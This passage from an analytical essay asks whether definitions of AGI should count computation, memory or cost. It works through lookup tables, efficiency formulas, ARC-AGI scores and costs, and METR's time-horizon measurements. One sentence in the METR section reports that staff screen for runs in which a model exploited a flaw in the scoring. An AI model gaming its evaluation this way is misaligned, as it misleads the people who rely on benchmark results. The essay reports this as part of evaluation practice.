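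If a definition requires only that a machine can eventually prove hard theorems, the search program meets it for every theorem that has a proof. The same method works on any task where a program can check the answer, such as writing a short program that passes a fixed set of tests. The search program is still not an AGI by any definition that requires breadth, because no simple checker can recognise a sensible remark in a conversation.

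### Storing every answer

Conversation needs a different method, which uses memory instead of time. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose programmers have stored every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it picks again from the conversations that match the exchange so far. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

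Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient or uses a gigantic table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

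The table would have to be very large. Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. A smaller table would store just one reply to each remark, so only the judge's 50 remarks would vary independently, but it would still need about 10^750 entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so at one atom per entry the table could cover only the judge's first five remarks. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

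Aaronson uses such a table to respond to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that no computer can do everything a human mathematician does. A table for a conversation of limited length is finite, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in principle. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass must therefore argue about resources. They could claim, for example, that every such program would need time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but nobody has proved this.

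Aaronson also discusses several writers' reply to John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. They agreed that a giant table would not understand its answers, but argued that a compact, efficient program has no room for a table, so explaining its success would require crediting it with abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to say whether efficiency decides if a program has a mind. A definition of AGI doesn't need so strong a claim. If a system passes a test on a computer far too small to hold the table, it can't be looking up its answers in a complete table.

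Block anticipated a definition with such a condition. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, and Block imagines their followers adding this to the definition. He replies that if intelligence must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, because our own methods may work only on short problems. If it only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, perhaps one with a smaller vocabulary and some tricks to save memory.

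A fixed budget postpones the problem, and by Block's own figures it excludes the plain table by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A small table with a bag of tricks might still pass a short, easy test, so the test must also be demanding. Block's other example, a computer that simulates every particle in your body, is harder to exclude. It would behave as you do, and its work would grow only in proportion to the time simulated. Block thinks that this computer would not be intelligent either. If he is right, no limit on resources is enough to identify real thought. But the definitions of AGI discussed so far mostly concern what a system can do, and a simulation that could do everything you can would be a serious candidate under them.

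### Definitions with a limit

Some researchers include limited knowledge and resources in their definition of intelligence. Pei Wang's 1995 definition, quoted in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), is the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system doesn't have enough time for exhaustive search, so it must choose which possibilities to consider. On this view, adding up a column of figures requires no intelligence, however long the column is, because the program doing it has everything it needs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) similarly defines general intelligence as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization". Neither definition sets a numerical limit, so a reader can't use them to decide whether a week of computation is too much.

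Ben Goertzel proposed a formula in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He replaced Legg and Hutter's weights with the environments and goals an agent is likely to meet. He and Eddie Monroe later gave a reason for this kind of specialisation. According to Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, any real intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures suited to its own surroundings. Goertzel calls the version that accounts for computation efficient pragmatic general intelligence:

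Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) η(Q) V(π, μ, g, T) / Q

Here ν(μ) is the probability of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the probability of goal g in it. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve that goal over T, a time-scale natural to the goal. Q is the amount of computing resources, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount on this goal. The sum covers all combinations of environment, goal, time-scale and amount of resources. Goertzel explains in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that an agent scores higher if it achieves the same results with fewer resources.

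Because the formula divides by Q, a system that fails at nearly everything can outscore one that succeeds but uses far more computation. An agent that fully achieves every goal using 100 units of computation scores 1/100, or 0.01. An agent that achieves only 5% as much using one unit scores 0.05, five times as high. The formula measures performance per unit of computation, so anyone using it to define AGI would also have to require a minimum level of performance. François Chollet's measure is also about efficiency, but it considers how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill.

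Legg and Hutter consider computing time only when they discuss how to build a practical test. They suggest replacing K with Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs 1,000 times longer then counts as about 10 bits more complex. But this program describes the environment, so the change affects how much each problem counts and still doesn't penalize the agent for the computing time it uses to solve it.

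The anytime test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe published in 2010 puts the agent under time pressure. According to the AGI Society, it measures how well an agent adapts across interactive environments generated by a program. The examiner can stop the test at any point and take a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. An agent still working on its first move when the examiner stops has achieved nothing. Because the test has no standard length, a score means little unless the examiner reports how long the test lasted.

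Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the budget part of the definition itself. The paper never describes a system simply as AGI. It uses the expression AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B), which means that agent A is an AGI relative to four things:

- 𝒯 is a family of tasks.
- μ is the probability of meeting each task. (Legg and Hutter use the same letter for an environment.)
- Π is a measure of performance.
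- B is a budget with separate limits on computation, memory, practice attempts, elapsed time and the use of tools.

Money is not one of the limits, though definitions based on paid work can include it through the price of labour. The agent must satisfy nine axioms. One of them, the breadth axiom, requires it to reach a chosen score on a chosen share of tasks within the budget B, for example at least 0.8 on 95% of them. Majumdar objects that a claim of generality without a budget "is not invariant under changes in computational scale". The same model might meet the breadth axiom with a week per task and fail it with a minute, but these results don't conflict if each is stated with its budget.

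Another axiom requires that an agent able to do each of two tasks can also do their combination without an explosive increase in resources. Majumdar gives polynomial growth as an example of an acceptable increase, so the new budget may be a fixed power of the old one. This is too generous, because exhaustive search takes 2^1000 steps for a 1,000-bit proof and 2^2000, the square of that, for a 2,000-bit proof. Squaring counts as polynomial growth, so the axiom would allow the exhaustive search it is meant to exclude. Limiting the new budget to a small multiple of the old one would work better. An original budget that a real machine could have would already exclude the search, but Majumdar leaves the size of the budget to whoever makes the claim.

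### Is this a matter for engineers?

Legg and Hutter think that efficiency is an important goal for AI research but does not belong in the definition of intelligence. They call resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits are superfluous if physics already imposes them on every machine. This is a reasonable reply to the extreme cases, since nobody will ever test a machine that has tried 2^1000 proofs or stored 10^750 replies. But physics allows a data centre to spend a year on a question that a clerk answers in a minute, and it does not determine whether the data centre has matched the clerk.

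Legg and Hutter argue that limits are wrong if they lead to obviously false judgments about intelligence. If a new kind of computer were vastly more powerful than today's, it would be odd to call machines built with it unintelligent because they had so much power. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. The rat example is a good objection to Goertzel's ratio, which would rank the rat higher if it used less computation, but not to a budget that both the rat and the person meet. The computer example is a problem for Wang's definition only if the computer has enough resources for everything it faces, and harder problems would make those resources insufficient again.

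Legg and Hutter also rely on a time limit in one of their arguments. They criticise a test by W. D. Smith that uses only problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They say agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough let them solve harder problems whose answers are easy to check. But exhaustive search already solves such problems given unlimited time, so the breakthrough would let agents solve more of them only if their time were limited.

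Aaronson's answer to the engineering view depends on how much the running times differ. Whether a computation takes 10 seconds or 20 looks like a matter for engineers, but he would treat the gap between 10 seconds and 10^(10^10) seconds as a difference in kind. He argues that we already make this distinction when we talk about what is known. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. A simple program would eventually find the next prime after it, yet nobody would have called that prime known. His explanation is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but no method proven to be fast for the second.

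This is a good argument for including some limit in a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether a week should count when an hour would not. A week is 168 times as long as an hour, which is much more like the gap between 10 and 20 seconds than the gaps this argument relies on. Complexity theory also deals with how the work grows as problems get larger, and a single famous conjecture has no rate of growth. To apply the theory to a model, researchers would need to give it increasingly hard problems and measure how quickly the amount of reasoning it needs grows.

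### How far a long run is from exhaustive search

Almost any limit rules out the search program. In 1,000 years, a computer checking a billion billion strings a second would cover proofs of up to about 94 bits, or 12 characters. Limits of one hour and 1,000 years both exclude the program from serious mathematics, so its failure doesn't help us choose between them. Someone who wants AGI to mean a replacement for office workers may need a strict limit, but a definition meant to capture a source of new mathematics could reasonably allow years.

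A run of a few days cannot come close to exhaustive search either. Suppose Astra writes 20 million tokens in a $1,000 run. If every token were a separate guess, the run would cover all strings of about 24 bits, or three characters. If Astra instead wrote a program that checked a billion strings a second for ten days, the program would cover all strings of only about six characters. A run of this length that finds a proof thousands of characters long must therefore have ruled out nearly all the possibilities without checking them.

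The model's training, its reasoning during the run, and hints from the people who set the problem may each have narrowed the search. We can't tell from the arithmetic how much each contributed, or whether the same abilities would help with a different kind of task. Deep Blue could only play chess, and it too chose its moves after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games.

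## Definitions that ask for efficient learning

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed judging a machine by how efficiently it learns. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building the necessary knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's developers did, or by training the program on more examples of the task. One of his examples is a table that stores situations with a good action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data the table could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found strategies that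 reliably beat it.

Developers make these purchases before anyone uses the system. A customer who pays for a long run buys computation afterwards, which counts very differently under Chollet's measure.

### What Chollet's formula counts

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how much the tasks required it to generalize. For systems that must reach a fixed level of skill, the formula is

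I = average over tasks of [ ω θ Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at a task, and ω is the value of reaching it.
- C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. Σ adds up the results for all such courses.
- GD is generalization difficulty. It is the share of the information in the shortest successful program that neither the training nor the initial system supplies.
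- P is prior knowledge, the share of that information the system contains before training.
- E is experience, the relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale.

Suppose two systems reach the same level at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. Each system's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, so a system that needs 0.3 of experience scores 1, and one that needs 0.8 scores 0.5. Repeated lessons count as experience only while the learner is still learning from them. If a fast learner has absorbed everything after ten of a hundred lessons, the other ninety don't lower its score. For a slow learner that needs all hundred, every lesson counts.

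Computation does not appear in the fraction. Chollet says he considered only how efficiently a system uses information, which he thought was the most useful focus for AI research at the time. He lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. A system that reasons for a week therefore scores as well as one that needs a minute, if both started with the same knowledge and had the same experience.

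Because Chollet's formula leaves out computation, it has an odd consequence for mathematics. It measures information by the length of the shortest program, however slowly that program runs, and exhaustive search is a very short program for proving theorems. A system that knows the axioms and can check a proof already contains nearly all of that program. On a strict reading, theorem proving then has almost no generalization difficulty for the system, and proving a famous conjecture would add almost nothing to its measured intelligence. Chollet meant the formula as a guide to building tests, and nobody can calculate it exactly. But it ignores the work needed to find a proof, which is the main reason hard proofs are hard.

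Chollet's rules for comparing machines with people also make it hard to use famous proofs as evidence of intelligence. The machine and the person must be able to learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge, and he says that comparing their best performances is not a comparison of intelligence. A language model has been trained on much of the published mathematics. Without knowing how much of a proof was already in the training data, nobody can tell how efficiently the model got from its training to the result.

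The formula also leaves some doubt about which part of an AI system is the learner. In Chollet's scheme, the intelligent system is the training method, and the trained network it produces for a game is a "skill program" that is not itself intelligent. Yet a model with fixed weights can work out the rules of a new game during a run and keep them in its notes. This counts as learning in tests that give a model an unfamiliar game. That seems right, although the model starts from scratch the next time unless someone saves the notes.

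Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Someone who learns slowly and then reasons brilliantly is an obvious difficulty for that reduction.

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on these ideas and runs competitions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Unlike most definitions, this one requires efficiency, but it doesn't specify which resource must be used efficiently, and a machine can be efficient with one resource and wasteful with another. Chollet's formula counts information, while the newest test in the series counts moves in a game.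 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

### What o3 paid for its score

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and draw the missing second grid of a new pair exactly. The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, for example that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from puzzles that developers have not seen.

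OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, the foundation tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, on 100 puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle and 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. Paying a person to solve one would cost about $5. The dollar figures are estimates, which the foundation later recalculated from the prices of a related model.

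The cheap setting gave o3 six attempts at each puzzle and the expensive one gave it 1,024. Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra money bought more attempts rather than longer reasoning in each. The expensive setting solved about twelve more puzzles, a small gain for an extra cost of about $38,000 per additional puzzle.

Critics called o3's approach brute force. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes the worry that a model with enough computing power could generate all possible answers and select the one that fits best. o3 could not literally have done this, because a typical grid has about 90 cells and ten available colours, which allows 10^90 answers, and o3 made 1,024 attempts. But searching through short programs is feasible and can solve a substantial share of the tasks. The winner of the first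 public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations, and Chollet says that simple enumeration could reach 50%. Success on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weaker evidence of flexible reasoning than the test's design suggests.

Chollet argued that o3 did more than apply extra computing power, because no amount of it would have produced these scores from GPT-4. He suspected that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, guided by a trained model. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training. Chollet's 2019 formula would count the training against o3, but not the $4,560.

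The price of such a score has since fallen sharply, even on a harder test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22% with an open model, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. ARC Prize puts the computing budget for competition entries at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. At that rate, Frieder matched o3's best score for roughly one eleven-thousandth of the price per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the year's winner reached 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% the year before.

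The 42 cents doesn't include the cost of training the model or adapting it to the puzzles. Some of the computation o3 used during the test may have moved into training, which the price per puzzle doesn't cover. Commercial models show evidence of this. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had not given the colours or mentioned ARC. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It adds that a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, until a "new" puzzle required hardly any adaptation. Chollet warned in 2019 about buying performance through training in this way.

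In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on the first two tests, while high efficiency still needed new science. Eleven months later, four teams had passed 85% within the competition's computing limits. Frieder attributes one entry's result to many complementary design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough. This suggests that engineering was enough for efficiency too, at least when efficiency means using little computation.

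### Learning the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Nothing changes until the player acts, so the games don't require fast reflexes. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

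The score depends on how many actions the machine takes. If a typical person finishes a level in 10 actions and the machine takes 20, the ratio is one half, and the machine gets the square of that, 25%. If it takes 100 actions, it gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a machine can reason for any length of time between them without losing points.

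For comparison, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten finished each one. The human standard for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Roughly half of those people took more actions than that, and the median excludes people who got stuck. An average tester would therefore probably score well below 100%, so a machine that scores 60% is not necessarily worse than a typical person.

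Every leading model scored below 1% in March. Less than six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 games that the foundation keeps private. That was in the standard harness, which gives all models the same simple interface and carries only a model's own reply from one turn to the next. In a second harness, the provider adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. The adapter uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at every effort setting:

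| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider adapter: score | Provider adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

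Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. This is still about eight times Sol's score.

### Few moves, much computation

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally uses about as few actions as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

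The comparison may favor Astra somewhat. Testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned a bonus for each game they solved, so they had reason to try moves instead of thinking them over. The test cut Astra off only if it used more than five times the human number of actions. A person with a day to plan every move might also need fewer moves.

Astra used few moves but was expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, and its 62.7% run cost about $475. The foundation paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they solved. The fairest comparison is with the human cost per solved game, which would have been about $31 if half of the attempts had succeeded, a tenth or less of what Astra cost.

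ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the energy a tester's brain uses, which would be about 0.067 cents per game at household electricity prices. By that measure, Astra cost about 500,000 times as much as a person. But OpenAI's prices have to cover chips, buildings, staff and perhaps a profit, as well as electricity. The human figure leaves out the other costs of keeping a person alive and willing to take the test, so wages are a better comparison for what a customer pays.

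An agent can therefore be efficient in actions while using a lot of computation. Like Legg and Hutter's equation, the action count ignores any computation done before a move. In another harness that let it run code, Astra wrote search programs for particular games, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and for moving guards. The searches did not count as actions. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that counting actions penalizes brute force, but it penalizes only brute force carried out through moves in the game.

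Even so, the action count matters to Chollet's view because it reflects experience, the E in his formula. A player has to try things to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, and no amount of reasoning alone can reveal them. If "as efficiently as a human" refers to experience, Astra met the standard on these games, and would have met it even with a week of reasoning between moves. Astra fell far short if the phrase refers to money. Anyone who cites the definition for or against Astra therefore has to choose one of these readings.

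When a model works on a problem in pure mathematics, it receives the statement of the problem at the start and has no unfamiliar environment to explore. A long run may therefore use an enormous amount of computation and almost no new experience. Counting the model's actions would not show whether that run was efficient.

### When more reasoning costs less

More reasoning usually costs more, and ARC Prize notes that the gains typically level off as thinking time increases. Astra's results in the standard harness don't fit this pattern. Maximum effort had both the highest score and the lowest total cost, at 62.7% for $26,098, while low effort scored 17.5% for $38,166.

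A likely explanation is that reasoning before a move reduces the number of moves needed. Each turn is another request to the model, which has to reread the game and its notes, so a model that reasons little can cost less per turn but more over the whole game. Whatever the cause, the effort setting is a poor substitute for a budget, because allowing only low effort would have raised the cost of this test by almost half and cut the score by more than two-thirds.

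The score doesn't rise steadily with effort, either. Astra scored twice as high with effort set to none as it did at low effort, and nobody has explained why. In the adapter, effort hardly affected the score. Astra reached 96.7% with effort set to none, 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. Keeping what the model had already worked out helped more than extra reasoning at each step. On the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and took less than a third of the time.

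Extra tokens can also be wasted. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Google's more expensive Deep Think mode used 138,000. Chollet and colleagues cite the puzzle as a sign that higher reasoning modes use more tokens even when the task doesn't need them. The length of a run is therefore not a reliable guide to how hard the problem is.

The foundation first planned to rank models without any special harness because it thought a future AGI should not need task-specific help. That objection doesn't apply to the adapter, a general tool that OpenAI did not build for these games, and the foundation now publishes both scores. Whether such software is part of the system is a separate question. The difference remains large in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, according to Faisal, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the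 standard harness with 81.2%.

Cheap systems are catching up here as well. Frieder's agent scored 75.56% on the competition version of ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics processor. As it played, the agent saved confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. Its score isn't directly comparable with Astra's, because Frieder designed the agent for these games and the competition uses a different set of games.

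### Passing the test without being AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules, no element of chance and definite goals, unlike much of what people deal with. ARC Prize's definition of AGI supports this caution, since doing well at 55 games is far from being able to acquire any skill a human can.

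Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but does not prove AGI. Marcus expects Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, describes a study in which AI agents had such trouble. The agents each had six days and $3,000 to do research. They ran experiments and wrote papers, but they kept pursuing weak ideas, and reviewers rejected the papers. The study predates Astra's release, so it shows only that a generous budget was not enough for earlier agents.

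Other critics doubt that the series measures generality. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that "There's nothing about ARC that's general", and called the original puzzles specific and weird. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as sufficient for AGI. A low score could still be informative, because a machine that can't learn a simple game that members of the public can learn lacks an ability they have.

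Critics often complain that the foundation replaces its tests as soon as machines pass them, so no result could ever count as AGI. The foundation openly describes its target as the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports plans for a new version every year up to the fifth.

In 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Under this rule, replacing an old test with a new one is fair, because the new test is part of the search for a remaining weakness, much like the second phase of Legg's test. But Chollet sets no deadline, whereas Legg gives his testers a month or two, so a designer following Chollet's rule can always ask for another year.

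The search seems to be getting harder. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before Astra's near-perfect score with the adapter. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, may strengthen the complaint. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary people can do these tasks easily, the new test will follow Chollet's rule, as the earlier ones did. If only exceptional people can do them, the standard will have changed from what is easy for regular people to what the best can do, and a machine could fail the test even if it could learn everything a typical person can.

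## Measuring ability by how long a human would take

ARC-AGI-3 scores a machine by how many moves it makes in a game. Most work can't be counted in moves, but researchers can time a skilled person doing it. Several proposals therefore rate a machine by the longest tasks it can do, where a task's length is the time a person needs to finish it.

This human time is easy to confuse with the machine's running time or the number of tokens it writes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known results measured in human time. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour result does not mean the machine worked for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. To estimate how much reasoning a customer has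 bought, the token count is a better guide than running time.

A long running time isn't evidence of ability. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which someone changing careers asked for a job-search website. OpenAI's previous model spent 13 minutes and 15 seconds building a finished site without asking any questions. Its newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into.

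### AGI for a given length of time

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed using human time to grade AGI. Under his definition, a *t*-AGI outperforms the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts get time *t* for each task. His examples show how the demands grow with *t*:

| Time *t* | Tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
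| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, blurring part of a photo |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Ngo grades AI systems by time mainly because staying coherent over a long task is hard, even for people. Training a model on long tasks also takes more computation. He judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He extends the scheme to groups with (*t*, *n*)-AGI, a system that beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people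 working together for a year.

The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo sets aside how many copies of the machine run and for how long, though he suggests that the principled measure would be the share of the world's computing power they need. He expected this to matter little, because a system that could do a task at all would almost always need a negligible share. But even a negligible share can cost far more than an expert's time.

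Measuring a task by how long an expert takes also leaves out the expert's training. A doctor may diagnose a patient within an hour, but only after years of study. Ngo chose experts because most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating them would mean little. Because the expert's training isn't counted, a machine could qualify as a one-hour AGI through what it learned in its own training, even if it could learn nothing new. This objection gets weaker as *t* grows, since Ngo's examples of a month's work include becoming proficient in a new field.

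Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, but quickly do rote mathematics that would take a person extremely long. A system might therefore beat experts at many month-long tasks and lose to them at some one-second tasks. Ngo's definition allows for such exceptions because it requires success only on most tasks, but a single value of *t* doesn't show them.

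An unsolved conjecture has no human completion time, because nobody has solved it. A machine that proves one has done something that years of human effort had not achieved. That doesn't make the machine a one-year AGI, because the proof is a single task and Ngo's definition requires success on most tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long tasks take people, credits METR with turning Ngo's idea into a measurement. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully at a stated rate, usually 50%.

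METR first times people on tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

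METR then runs each model six times on every task, in a harness that gives it tools. The runs have limits on tokens and time. Staff check afterwards for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and they also check whether the token limit was high enough. The horizon is therefore meant to show what a model can do with an ample budget, and it doesn't include the cost of the run.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

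log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human would take, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how fast the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and its odds halve with every doubling. On an eight-hour task its odds are 1 to 2, a 33% chance. On a one-hour task they are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is one hour.

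A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest horizons

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated its results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives all but the last of these estimates:

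| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6, which METR added in February. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. The top of the interval is more than twelve times the bottom, because the model solves nearly all of METR's tasks and its few failures give little information about where the curve should cross 50%. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview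 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

When a model is this close to the limit of the test, small choices in the analysis matter more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Errors in the human times could matter even more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

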